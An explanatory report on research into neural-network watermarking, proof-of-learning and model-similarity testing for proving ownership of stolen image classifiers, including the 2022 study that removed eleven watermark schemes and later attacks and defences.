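# Model watermarking and ownership verification research at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy

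## How a watermark identifies a stolen neural network

Model watermarking is a way to show that one neural network derives from another. Before releasing a network (the source model), its owner trains a hidden message into it and keeps the key for reading the message secret. If the owner later applies the key to a suspicious network and recovers the message, that network is probably a surrogate model, meaning one derived from the source model rather than built independently.

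The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) is a leading computer security conference that has met every year since 1980, according to its *Call for Posters* for 2026. It has also published "SoK" (systematization of knowledge) papers since 2010, as recorded in the archive *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge*. Their purpose, according to S&P's 2026 call for papers, is to "evaluate, systematize, and contextualize existing knowledge".

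Most of the subject's vocabulary comes from *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), the extended version of a paper for S&P 2022. It sorts eleven watermarking schemes for image classifiers into four families and removes all eleven marks.

### Two routes of theft

The direct way to steal a network is to copy its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine what the network does. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) considers a customer who buys a trained network from a company, then copies the file and resells it. Anyone who holds the weights has white-box access.

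A network can also be stolen without copying its file. Many owners keep the weights on their own servers and sell only the answers, so a customer sends in an image and gets back a label. In model extraction, a customer with this black-box access submits many unlabelled images, records the answers and trains a new network, called a surrogate, on the pairs. The surrogate's weights are new, but its maker has skipped the expensive work of labelling data. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, extracted a small image classifier with 50,000 queries, using only the final label from each answer.

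Owners would presumably rather prevent theft than detect it, but a thief's queries can look exactly like an honest customer's, as Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*. Any defence that blurs or withholds answers therefore also worsens the service for honest customers. A watermark does not prevent theft, and it is useful only once the owner has found a suspect model and can query it or inspect its internals. Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) accept this limit in *DAWN* and leave out of consideration a thief who keeps the copied model for private use. Watermarking can therefore deter only thieves who intend to deploy what they stole.

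A model watermark sits in the network and lets the owner recognise it, whereas an output watermark sits in a text or picture and lets a reader recognise which system produced it. One scheme below slightly blurs this distinction because the owner alters the outputs, but the aim is still to mark any network that a thief trains on them.

### Embedding, extraction and the decision threshold

Large networks have far more weights than their task requires, so many different settings of the weights work about equally well, and watermarking chooses one that contains a mark. The owner of a photograph can alter its pixels directly and measure how far the marked picture departs from the original. Li, Wang and Barni (2021) explain in *A survey of Deep Neural Network watermarking techniques* that this approach does not transfer to networks, because there may be no finished unmarked network to start from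 and the size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to the damage to performance. Most schemes therefore add the mark during training and judge the damage by testing the network on its task.

Lukas and colleagues describe every scheme with two procedures. Embed(T, m, M) takes a secret key T, a message m and a network M, and returns a marked network. Extract(T, M) takes the key and any network, and returns whatever message it finds there. The verifier then compares the extracted message with the original. The success rate is the number of matching bits divided by the length of the message:

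Δ(a, b) = (1/N) Σ δ(aᵢ, bᵢ)

Here N is the length, and δ is 1 where two bits agree and 0 where they differ. The watermark counts as present if the success rate reaches the decision threshold θ, and as removed otherwise.

Multi-bit schemes carry a message the owner chooses, such as a serial number, while zero-bit schemes record only that a mark exists. The same formula covers both, because one can write a zero-bit mark as a string of ones, with a 1 for every secret test the network passes. A network that passes 87 of 100 tests has a success rate of 0.87.

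A useful watermark has to meet several requirements, and three of them matter most for evidence of theft:

- **Robustness**: the message extracted from a surrogate model stays close to the message extracted from the source model, whatever the thief did in between.
- **Integrity**: a network whose maker never had access to the source model yields a low success rate.
- **Fidelity**: the marked network does its job about as well as an unmarked one.

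A robust watermark is useful only if it also has integrity, meaning that it doesn't implicate networks that weren't stolen. As Lukas and colleagues note, an extraction procedure for a zero-bit scheme could return all ones for every network. No attack would defeat it, but it would identify every network as stolen. Robustness also trades off against fidelity, and both trade off against capacity, the number of bits the mark can hold. Li and colleagues draw these three properties as the corners of a triangle.

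### Writing bits into the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues introduced the oldest of the eleven schemes in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017). It belongs to the family that Lukas and colleagues call parameter encoding. The scheme hides a message in one convolutional layer, which is made up of many small grids of weights (filters) that slide across the image. Reading the message takes three steps.

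1. Average all the filters in the layer into a single filter. A thief can shuffle the order of the filters without changing what the network does, and the average is the same in any order.
2. Lay the averaged weights out as one list and multiply it by the secret key, a matrix of random numbers with one row for each bit of the message.
3. Look at the sign of each result. Zero or above is a 1, below zero is a 0.

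The owner embeds the message by adding a second term to the quantity that training minimises. The first term penalises mistakes on the task, and the second penalises message bits that come out wrong. The key stays fixed while the weights change, so training finds weights that both classify images and give the right signs. In the main example, the averaged filter had 576 weights and carried 256 bits. The marked network misclassified 7.97 percent of test images, against 8.04 percent for an unmarked one, which is no real difference.

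Writing the bits into an already trained network worked much worse, raising the network's error to 10.57 percent by the time every bit read correctly. Reading the unmodified network with the key got 53 percent of the bits wrong, about the same as random guessing.

The drawback is that the owner needs white-box access to the suspect model. The key also fits only a layer of one particular shape. Lukas and colleagues observe that the watermark extraction procedure is undefined if a thief extracts the model into a network of a different design.

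### Secret questions with chosen answers

The scheme of Adi and colleagues needs only black-box access. They describe it as a good use of a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that makes a network give a particular wrong answer to particular inputs. The owner collects 100 abstract images unrelated to the network's task and assigns each a random class, such as "automobile". These labelled images form the trigger set. During training, the owner adds two of them to every batch of ordinary images until the network has memorised them all. To test a suspect network, the owner submits the 100 images and counts how many receive their assigned labels.

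Lukas and colleagues class this scheme as model independent because choosing the images doesn't require the source model. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the marked networks gave the chosen answer for all 100 trigger images. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 93.81 percent for a network trained with the triggers from the start and 93.42 percent for one trained without them.

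A trigger set of this kind survives copying, since the copy has the same weights. It may not survive extraction, in which a thief trains a surrogate on the network's answers. Jia and colleagues show why with a tiny network that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if their sum exceeds 1. The owner adds a secret rule that the network outputs 1 whenever the second number is −1. A thief who queries the network only with numbers between 0 and 1 never triggers the rule. The surrogate learns the sum almost perfectly, but outputs 0 when the owner tests it with −1. The same thing happened in a small but real network for reading handwritten digits, where images with a trigger activated different and fewer neurons than ordinary images did. The network had in effect learned two separate tasks, and extraction copied only the one for ordinary images.

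### Triggers that share features with ordinary data

Jia and colleagues tried to make the two tasks inseparable. Their entangled watermark starts with images from one class, adds a small pattern such as a square, and labels the results as a different, target class. Training then alternates. The network sees some batches of ordinary images, followed by a batch that mixes trigger images with genuine images of the target class. For the mixed batch the owner minimises

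L = L_CE − κ · Σ SNNL

where L_CE is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and SNNL (soft nearest neighbour loss) measures, layer by layer, how thoroughly the two groups of images overlap in the network's internal representation. The minus sign means that training rewards overlap, and the weight κ sets how much. The network ends up using the same neurons for the triggers as for the target class. A thief who asks only ordinary questions should then pick up the response to the trigger along with everything else.

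The watermark survived extraction to a fair extent. After subtracting the rate for unmarked networks, surrogates still gave the chosen answer on an average of 38 percent of trigger images, compared with about 6 percent for ordinary triggers. The rate was 66 percent on handwritten digits but only 19 percent on CIFAR-10, where ordinary triggers reached 8 percent. Marking reduced accuracy by 0.81 percentage points on average and by about 3 in the worst case. Lukas and colleagues put the scheme in a third family, model-dependent watermarks, because the owner uses a trained source model to pick the classes and place the pattern.

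### Falsifying a few answers

DAWN, a scheme by Szyller and colleagues, leaves the source model unchanged, and the thief embeds the watermark while training the stolen copy. Lukas and colleagues call DAWN active because it operates while the model is serving customers. It sits between the model and the customer and handles each query.

1. It runs the image through a keyed hash, a function that turns any input into a random-looking number that nobody can predict without the secret key.
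2. If the first half of that number falls below a set cutoff, the query joins the trigger set. The cutoff fixes the share of queries that do, typically under 0.5 percent.
3. For those queries, the second half of the number decides how to shuffle the model's most probable classes, and the customer receives the wrong answer that results.

The hash always gives the same result for the same image, so repeating a query does not reveal that an answer is false. Szyller and colleagues also propose hashing a coarse summary of the image, so that a slightly altered copy gives the same result. A thief who trains a network on all the answers also trains it on the false ones, and a large enough network memorises them. Each customer gets a different trigger set because each sends different queries, so a match also identifies the account behind the theft. Honest customers receive false answers at the same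 rate.

The other seven schemes are variations on these ideas. Content uses triggers with a fixed patch, Noise uses triggers with a fixed noise pattern, and Unrelated uses pictures from a different domain. Frontier Stitching and Blackmarks use adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. DeepMarks writes messages into the weights, and DeepSigns writes them into the activity of a hidden layer.

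### How many matches count as evidence

An unrelated network will give some of the chosen answers by luck. Shafieinejad and colleagues reason that if the labels are random, the expected number of lucky matches is the size of the trigger set divided by the number of classes, and the verifier has to allow for them. Adi and colleagues tested unmarked networks and found that they matched 7.0 percent of the trigger labels with ten classes and 1.0 percent with a hundred, which is close to what guessing would give.

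Choosing the threshold is hard, and Lukas and colleagues complain that most papers proposing the schemes don't establish where it should be. To measure it for each scheme, Lukas and colleagues generated 100 random keys of length 100 and tried them on 30 unmarked networks for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then fitted a normal curve to the matches and set the threshold so that an unmarked network would pass 5 percent of the time.

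The threshold for Adi's scheme can be checked by hand. Calculations from here on are this report's own unless a source is named. With 100 triggers and ten classes, an unrelated network matches 100 × 0.1 = 10 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. On a normal curve, 5 percent of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the cutoff is 10 + 1.645 × 3, or about 14.9 matches. This gives a threshold of 0.149, compared with the 0.1504 that Lukas and colleagues measured. With 1,000 classes, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation about 0.32, which gives 0.0062, compared with a measured 0.0066. For Uchida's scheme, where an unrelated network has a 50 percent chance of matching each of 100 bits, the same method gives 0.582, and the measured values were 0.5798 and 0.5817.

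The 1,000-class threshold is less than one match in 100, so a single chance match is enough to identify a model as stolen. The probability of at least one such match is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent, nearly twice the intended false-positive rate. The normal curve is a poor fit when the expected number of matches is so small.

Even a true 5 percent chance of an accidental pass is far too high for an accusation, since an owner who tested 100 innocent networks would expect to accuse five of them. The loose threshold makes more sense for a study of removal, because the attacker has to push the matches almost down to the level of chance before the mark counts as gone. An owner going to court would want a stricter threshold, which is easy to get. If the owner demands 30 matches out of 100 in the ten-class case, the chance of an accidental pass drops to about 2.4 in 100 million.

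But a higher bar also means that a thief has to remove less of the watermark. On CIFAR-10, the entangled watermark kept only 19 percentage points above chance after extraction. Adding back the 10 points expected by chance gives 29 percent, which would still miss a bar of 30. Using more triggers allows a lower bar. With 1,000 triggers, an unrelated ten-class network would match about 100, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so matching 19 percent would be more than nine standard deviations above chance. Szyller and colleagues make the same point with the exact binomial formula. For a network with 256 classes and 70 triggers, they can tolerate errors on 80 percent of the triggers and still keep the chance of an accidental pass below 1 in 2⁶⁴. However, a network can memorise only so many false answers before its accuracy suffers, which limits the number of triggers.

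These calculations assume that an unrelated network answers the triggers at random. That seems about right for abstract images with random labels, but it fails for Frontier Stitching, whose triggers are adversarial examples with their true labels. A network trained to resist adversarial examples, without any access to the source model, will classify many of these triggers correctly. Lukas and colleagues measured a threshold of 0.7164 for that scheme on ImageNet, and they warn that such training can push an independent network's score even higher. The calculations also don't cover an accuser who picks the triggers after seeing the suspect network's answers.

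## The 2022 test of eleven watermarking schemes

The papers introducing the eleven schemes all claimed robustness, but in different senses. Most did not specify whether the claim covered model extraction. Adi and colleagues assumed a thief with limited computing time, and only the papers on the entangled watermark, Frontier Stitching and DAWN claimed robustness to any removal attack. Each research group had also tested its own scheme, usually against a small set of attacks. Lukas and colleagues gathered 29 attacks, ran them against all eleven schemes under the same rules, and found that none was robust.

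### The rules of the test

The source models were two image classifiers with the standard ResNet design. One, trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, reached 94.20 percent accuracy. The other, trained on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, reached 75.48 percent. An attack succeeded if it pushed the recovered share of the message below the decision threshold and produced a surrogate model at most five percentage points less accurate than the source model, a difference called the stealing loss. Without the limit on stealing loss, the test would be trivial, because anyone can destroy a watermark by ruining the model's accuracy.

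Schemes and attacks both have adjustable settings, and a poor choice could make a good scheme look weak. Lukas and colleagues therefore tried several settings for each and treated the choice as a zero-sum game. The attacker's payoff V is the surrogate's accuracy if the attack succeeds and zero if it fails. The defender picks settings d to keep the payoff low, and the attacker picks settings a to make it high:

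min over d of ( max over a of V(d, a) )

The paper calls the solution a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Strictly speaking, the attacker moves last in the formula, which can be harsher on the defender than an equilibrium. A security test should arguably err on the side of being too hard on the defender.

Attackers who altered the source model's weights got a third of the training images, and the owner kept the other two thirds. Attackers who trained a new network on the source model's outputs got every training image but no labels. Lukas and colleagues released their code as the Watermark-Robustness-Toolbox so that designers can test new schemes against the same attacks.

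### Why the attacks work

The mildest attacks, called input preprocessing, leave the stolen network unchanged and alter each image before it enters the network. The thief might blur the image, add noise or compress it as a JPEG. A lightly blurred cat is still recognizable, but a trigger that depends on fine detail may stop working. These attacks often lowered the number of matches without removing the watermark. Blurring did remove the watermarks of Adi's scheme and the Noise scheme on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet.

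Model modification changes the network's weights to remove the watermark. The spare capacity that lets an owner embed a watermark also lets a thief find equally accurate weights without it. The simplest method is fine-tuning, which trains the network further on ordinary images without reinforcing its responses to the triggers. A rougher version first penalises large weights so heavily that accuracy drops, then retrains the network to recover its accuracy with different weights. Fine-pruning disables neurons that stay inactive on ordinary images, on the theory that they probably serve the triggers. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that acts like the trigger, then trains the network to ignore it.

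Among the model extraction attacks, plain retraining starts the surrogate from random weights, while transfer learning starts from a public network already trained on different images, Google's Open Images. That network can already detect simple features, so it learns faster and relies less on copying the source model's low-level features, where Lukas and colleagues suspect some watermarks are stored.

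They also designed attacks against particular schemes. The one against Uchida's, called weight shifting, exploits the averaging of a layer's filters. The owner needs the key to read the bits from the average, as the signs of weighted sums, but a thief can compute the average itself without the key. Write Wᵢ for each filter and W̄ for their average. The thief subtracts λ times the average from every filter:

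W′ᵢ = Wᵢ − λW̄

The average of the new filters is then

W̄′ = W̄ − λW̄ = (1 − λ)W̄

The shift multiplies every sum the key produces by 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5 the sums are half as large but keep their signs, so the message is still fully readable. Near λ = 1 they almost vanish, and small disturbances determine their signs. Beyond 1 the factor is negative and every bit flips. The thief doesn't know which layer holds the message, so the attack shifts all the convolutional layers. It can also add a little random noise, and it then fine-tunes the network to recover its accuracy. The shift itself preserves the differences between filters, which may be why the network recovers so well.

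If all 100 bits of a watermark were flipped, an owner who also checked for the inverted message would still have strong evidence, because an unrelated network would get every bit wrong with a probability of only 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The study counts a flipped mark as removed because only high scores pass its threshold.

Feature permutation works against DeepSigns, which reads its message from hidden neurons in a fixed order. The thief shuffles the neurons along with their connections, which scrambles the message without changing the network's answers. *A hitchhiker's guide to white-box neural network watermarking robustness* describes a countermeasure. Smooth retraining works against DAWN. The thief submits several cropped or flipped versions of each image and trains on the average answer, so that the true answers outweigh an occasional false one.

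### What survived and what it cost to remove

On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each scheme had a stealing loss of less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, the loss was at most two points, except for the entangled watermark, where it was three. The table lists the watermarks that, according to Lukas and colleagues, survived four of the attacks.

| Attack | Survivors on CIFAR-10 | Survivors on ImageNet |
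|---|---|---|
| Retraining, same architecture | Entangled, DAWN | Entangled, Frontier Stitching |
| Retraining, different architecture | DAWN | Entangled, Frontier Stitching, Blackmarks |
| Transfer learning | DAWN | Noise, Blackmarks |
| Weight shifting | Noise, Entangled, Frontier Stitching, DAWN | Content, Noise, Unrelated, Adi, Entangled, Blackmarks, DAWN |

The entangled watermark survived plain retraining on both datasets, as its designers intended. Transfer learning removed it on both, and on CIFAR-10 changing the architecture was enough to remove it. The three schemes that embed the watermark in weights or hidden activations failed in every row.

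No single attack removed every watermark on ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues then combined transfer learning with label smoothing, which trains the surrogate on labels that give every class some probability. They report that the combination removed all eleven watermarks on both datasets, so a thief who uses it doesn't need to know which scheme the owner chose.

The results for DAWN are inconsistent. Lukas and colleagues write that transfer learning alone removes every watermark on CIFAR-10, but their table shows DAWN surviving it, and elsewhere they write that only smooth retraining removes DAWN on that dataset. Lukas (2024), in *Analyzing Threats of Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis with a revised version of the study, keeps both the claim and the conflicting table. If the table is right, label smoothing must have enabled the combined attack to remove DAWN. The main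 finding doesn't depend on this, because smooth retraining also removes DAWN.

Removing a watermark by transfer learning took 23 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $10, at $0.43 an hour. Training the ImageNet classifier from scratch took about 100 hours and cost $43. Lukas and colleagues conclude that computing costs are unlikely to deter a thief, which seems right, although these figures leave out whatever the owner charges for queries. The thief saves only $33 in computing, so the labels are presumably worth more to them.

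*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reached a similar conclusion about a different set of eleven schemes, all based on trigger sets. Its attacks, designed with knowledge of each scheme, broke all eleven.

### How much the thief needs to have

The case is weakest on the amount of data the attacks need. On CIFAR-10, transfer learning needed about 5,000 unlabelled images and retraining about 20,000. On ImageNet, a successful extraction needed at least 500,000, or 39 percent of the training set. *Neural Dehydration* (2023), which proposes a removal attack for thieves with little data, says extraction requires over 30 percent of the training data and calls this usually impractical, because companies train on private data. Transfer learning on CIFAR-10 needed only 10 percent, but those 5,000 images came from the owner's training set,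 which few real thieves would have.

Extraction worked poorly when the thief had only images from another domain. In an attack called Knockoff Nets, which trains a surrogate from scratch on such images, nearly all the watermarks survived on CIFAR-10, and Lukas and colleagues could not get an accurate surrogate on ImageNet. An owner whose images are hard to obtain, such as a hospital with rare scans, may therefore be safer from extraction than the main result suggests. Lukas and colleagues point out that larger pretrained networks should reduce the amount of data a thief needs. These networks also give developers less reason to steal a model, since they can legitimately start from the same network.

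This objection is much weaker once a thief has the weights. Modification attacks using only a third of the training images removed every watermark on CIFAR-10 and all but the entangled one on ImageNet. DAWN never marks the source model itself, so the attacker first had to extract a copy of the model.

The experiments covered only image classifiers, on two datasets. Results on one dataset did not carry over reliably to the other, and watermarks were generally harder to remove on ImageNet.

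### Watermarks designed since

Lukas and colleagues end with guidelines for anyone who claims a watermark is robust. Designers should test on both a small dataset and one with large images and many classes, and report how much data and how many true labels the attacker had. They should explain how they set the decision threshold, list all the settings they tried, and give running times relative to training from scratch. They should also check accuracy class by class, because some marked networks had unlearned an entire class, which on ImageNet lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percent. Lukas and colleagues also call for testing against a wider range of attacks, including ones that adapt to the scheme. The researchers do not conclude that watermarking is impossible, and they mention fingerprints as a promising alternative.

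One way out of the cycle of new schemes and new attacks is to prove that a watermark will survive. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, do this for small changes to the weights. Their verifier makes many copies of the suspect network, adds random noise to the weights of each, counts how many triggers each copy gets right, and takes the median score. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and a thief moves the weights by a total distance of less than ε (the square root of the summed squares of all the changes). The median after the attack then cannot be lower than a particular percentile of the noisy scores before it, given by

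Φ(−ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. For ε = σ this is about 0.16. If 90 correct triggers out of 100 marks the 16th percentile of the noisy scores before the theft, no change smaller than σ can bring the median below 90. To make those scores high, the owner trains the network on the triggers while adding noise to its weights.

The guarantee covers weight changes only up to ε, and a thief can exceed that by training for longer or with larger steps. It also requires white-box access, although Bansal and colleagues report that the watermark outlasts earlier ones even when the owner can only query the suspect model. They tested fine-tuning with as much labelled data as the owner had, and distillation (training on the source model's answers) that started from the stolen weights. The proof does not cover extraction from a random start, because the distance between the new weights and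 the old ones is not a useful measure there. They concede that another approach resists such extraction better. This gap alone puts the scheme below the 2022 study's standard. Bansal and colleagues also assume that a high trigger score implies ownership, whereas the guidelines require a derived threshold.

*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, S&P 2024) mainly addresses extraction. Its triggers combine parts of ordinary images. For example, the owner might paste part of an aeroplane picture onto a car picture in a secret arrangement and train the network to label the result "bird". The training also keeps the network's output for these collages close to its output for real aeroplanes and cars, so that a surrogate that learns those two classes should learn the collages too. Finally, the owner trains the network to label other mixtures of the two "aeroplane" or "car", which makes the secret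 arrangement harder to find.

Lv and colleagues tested four extraction attacks on five datasets of images, text and speech. For ordinary classifiers, the surrogates gave the chosen answer to 82.84 percent of triggers on average, well above the threshold of 30 percent. The lowest rate was 59.20 percent, on a face dataset with 1,283 classes. When the surrogate had a different architecture, the average on CIFAR-10 fell to 64.04 percent. In a separate comparison with different architectures, the entangled watermark's rate was only 3.37 percent, consistent with its failure on CIFAR-10 in 2022. The rate was 81.05 percent after the surrogate was fine-tuned and 69.68 percent after it was pruned.

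Lv and colleagues followed the guidelines in several respects. Their tests included a task with many classes and query images from other domains, and they set the threshold by measuring marked and unmarked networks. But they did not use ImageNet, and their CIFAR-10 source model was 81.82 percent accurate, compared with 94.20 percent in the 2022 study. Their extraction attacks also left out the combination of transfer learning and label smoothing that had removed all the other watermarks.

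*SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on thieves who have the model's weights. Attacks like Neural Cleanse don't need the exact trigger, because a watermarked network usually responds to many rough approximations of it. Specificity-Enhanced Watermarking (SEW) therefore also trains the network on images that carry noisy versions of the trigger but keep their true labels, so that it learns to respond only to something very close to the original. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the noise the trigger could tolerate fell from 0.3569 to 0.0364.

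The extra images made the watermark much harder to remove. After Dehydra, the attack proposed in *Neural Dehydration*, the network still gave the chosen answer to 98.67 percent of triggers, compared with 2.67 percent without the extra images. After two other attacks that reconstruct triggers, the figures were 97.67 and 98.33 percent. These rates are so high that the exact threshold hardly matters. Neural Cleanse failed to recover a usable trigger, and fine-tuning and pruning removed the watermark only after ruining the network's accuracy. A thief could instead add noise to incoming images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 cut the matches to 15 percent, but it also cut ordinary accuracy from 92.97 to 62.56 percent.

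Qiu and colleagues used datasets with up to 200 classes, though none with large images, and they did not test extraction. They argue that a thief with enough data for extraction would rather train their own model. But the attackers in the 2022 test had unlabeled images, so they could not simply have done that. The argument is also weaker for the openly released models that SEW is meant to protect, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can query the model as often as they like, for free and without the owner noticing.

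## Training records and model comparison as evidence of ownership

An owner has to embed a watermark before the network is stolen, and loses that evidence if the watermark is removed. Owners could instead keep a record of the training, which a thief presumably lacks, or directly compare their network's behaviour with that of the suspected copy. S&P has published a proposal of each kind, and neither changes the network.

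### Rerunning parts of the training

Several of the researchers behind the entangled watermark co-wrote *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, S&P 2021), which starts from how networks learn. Training consists of thousands of small steps. At each step, the gradient descent algorithm takes a batch of examples and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the errors on that batch. The batches are random, so only the trainer knows the exact path the weights took.

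The owner keeps a log of the training run. Every k steps, the owner saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, in the log. The log also records the examples in each batch, a cryptographic signature of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which scales the size of each step. The owner encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.

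To check a stretch of training, the verifier loads the checkpoint at step t, repeats the next k steps with the logged data, and compares the resulting weights W′ with the logged weights W. The stretch passes if

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where d is a measure of distance and δ is a tolerance. The verifier needs the tolerance because graphics processors introduce small random differences each time they repeat a computation, and these add up. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained for 200 passes of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in all. They expressed the error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained networks. Repeating a single step gave an error of 0.001. Repeating the entire training, with the same starting weights and batches, gave 0.955, so the rerun ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated network would. A verifier can therefore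 check only short stretches.

The verifier also examines the starting weights. Without this check, a thief could train the stolen network for a few more steps, log them, and claim the stolen weights were a lucky starting point. The starting weights must either look like random draws from a standard distribution or come with their own training record. On CIFAR-10, weights failed the randomness test after an average of seven training steps.

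A thief might also train a fresh network briefly and then switch to the stolen weights, which puts one false step among thousands of real ones. A verifier who reran one random step per pass would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. A jump to unrelated weights is far bigger than any normal step, so the verifier ranks the changes between checkpoints in each pass by size and reruns the Q largest.

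Logging takes almost no extra computation, and many developers already save a checkpoint after every pass. The main burdens are storage and checking, and reducing one increases the other. The table lists both for this classifier, assuming the verifier reruns one stretch of training per pass. The classifier has about 270,000 weights, each taking four bytes.

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints stored | Storage | Steps rerun | Share of training |
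|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 200 | 0.2 GB | 78,000 | 100% |
| 100 | 780 | 0.8 GB | 20,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 200 | 0.3% |

Model checkpoints are usually saved once per pass over the training data, and at that interval checking takes as much computation as training. The verifier also has to see the training data for every stretch it checks, which owners of private data may not want. By the paper's formula, checking in stretches of 100 steps would reveal practically the whole dataset, while checking single steps would reveal about 40 percent of it.

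Even a perfect training record covers only a model's weights and networks that someone openly builds on them. Jia and colleagues concede that such a record cannot link a model to a surrogate made by extraction. A thief who extracts a model does train the surrogate, and could presumably produce a genuine record of that training.

### Forging a training record

The scheme is secure only if forging a record takes at least as much computation as honest training. Jia and colleagues conjectured, with support from experiments, that working backwards from the final weights takes at least one gradient computation per step, the same as going forwards. But a forger needs only a path that stays within the tolerance, even if training could not have taken it.

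Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, published at S&P 2022, build such a path in three steps.

1. Draw random starting weights from the permitted distribution, then put the largest number where the stolen network has its largest weight, the second largest where it has its second largest, and so on. The numbers still pass the randomness test, but they now lie much closer to the stolen weights.
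2. Space the checkpoints evenly between the starting weights and the stolen ones, so that neighbours differ by less than δ.
3. Alter the training images, too slightly for a person to see, until the network at each checkpoint fits them almost perfectly. Training on them then hardly moves the weights.

When the verifier reruns a stretch of training, the weights barely move, and they are already within δ of the next checkpoint. On CIFAR-10, altering the images cut the squared length of the gradient from 61.13 to 0.12.

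Each forged step takes 31 gradient computations, one to update the weights and three for each of ten rounds of altering the images. Honest training takes 78,000, so forgery takes less computation if the record has fewer than about 2,516 steps. In timed experiments on CIFAR-10, forgeries of 1,000 to 4,000 steps passed verification and took less time than training. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the range was only 1,300 to 1,700 steps. A faster version of the attack, which alters all the batches between two checkpoints together, widened the CIFAR-100 range to 1,500 to 4,000 steps. The attack also worked with a different half of the dataset from the owner's, so the verifier could not expose the forger by looking for altered copies of the owner's images.

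Congyu Fang and the seven researchers who proposed the scheme then re-examined it. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) agrees that the scheme is insecure but finds that the earlier attack depends on loose settings. For CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had assumed 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 0.1, although the verifier chooses both. When Fang and colleagues cut both values to a tenth, the attack failed.

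Their own attacks need less computation and are more reliable. In the simplest, the forger spaces out the checkpoints as before but logs a learning rate close to zero. The weights then barely change, whatever the data, so the forger can use random images. Each checkpoint takes at most as much computation as running one input through the network. The earlier attack takes at least 43,100 times as much, with ten rounds of alteration and 100 steps between checkpoints. The forgery passed even when the verifier reran every step.

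Another attack exploits the ranking of steps by size. In each pass, the forger takes five real training steps with a large learning rate and invents the rest, so a verifier who reruns the five largest changes finds only real ones. Jia and colleagues anticipated this attack in 2021 and suggested adding some random checks.

Fang and colleagues also propose a better tolerance, which depends on the size of the step. If g is the logged change in the weights and g′ is the change when the verifier reruns it, the stretch passes only if

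‖g − g′‖ < min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

The tolerance is now close to zero for a rerun that barely changes the weights. This rule stopped every attack the researchers tested, but they can't prove that it would stop all others. They also can't rule out that someone will find a series of genuine training steps that leads to the stolen weights and takes little computation. Their own attempts to find one failed, and in one experiment no training image produced a step that brought a fresh network closer to the stolen one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists making the method scalable and resistant to forgery among its unsolved problems.

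Owners who timestamp their records before releasing a model have a simpler defence, because a forged record of the same weights would carry a later date. In a dispute over an exact copy, a dated hash of the weights might then be as good evidence as the full record. The full record matters more if the thief, perhaps an employee, registers the model first.

### Measuring how alike two networks are

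Model comparison needs no preparation during training. *Copy, Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), presented at S&P 2022, describes DeepJudge, a tool that runs the owner's network and the suspect network on the same test inputs and measures how differently they respond. The inputs have to be ones on which copies agree and independent networks differ. Ordinary images would be of little use, since any two good classifiers agree on most of them.

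With black-box access, DeepJudge uses adversarial examples made from the owner's network. It starts with images that the network classifies confidently and alters them until the network gets them wrong. A copy has inherited much the same boundaries between classes, so it makes many of the same mistakes, while an independent network still classifies most of the images correctly. The robustness distance captures this as the difference in accuracy on the altered images T:

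RobD = |Rob(suspect, T) − Rob(owner's, T)|

A second measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, compares the probabilities that the two networks assign to each class.

With white-box access, DeepJudge can also compare how neurons inside the two networks respond. For each neuron in a chosen layer, it adjusts an image until the neuron responds more strongly than it did to any training image. It then computes four distances between the networks' responses to these images, two for individual neurons and two for whole layers. At each level, one distance compares the size of the responses and the other compares which neurons switch on.

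To set a threshold for each distance, Chen and colleagues measured it for networks they had trained independently. They calculated a lower bound for these networks at 99 percent confidence and multiplied it by a factor α, which was 0.9 for the black-box distances and 0.6 for the white-box ones. A smaller α makes DeepJudge less likely to call a suspect network a copy, although the paper states the reverse. DeepJudge declares the suspect a copy if more than half of the distances are below their thresholds. When it uses only the two black-box distances, both must be below.

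The table shows average black-box results on CIFAR-10, where the owner's network was 84.8 percent accurate.

| Suspect network | Accuracy | Robustness distance (threshold 0.816) | Jensen–Shannon distance (threshold 0.537) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, trained on other images | 84.9% | 0.926 | 0.615 | Not a copy |
| All layers fine-tuned | 79.9% | 0.192 | 0.162 | Copy |
| 60% of weights pruned | 81.1% | 0.318 | 0.233 | Copy |
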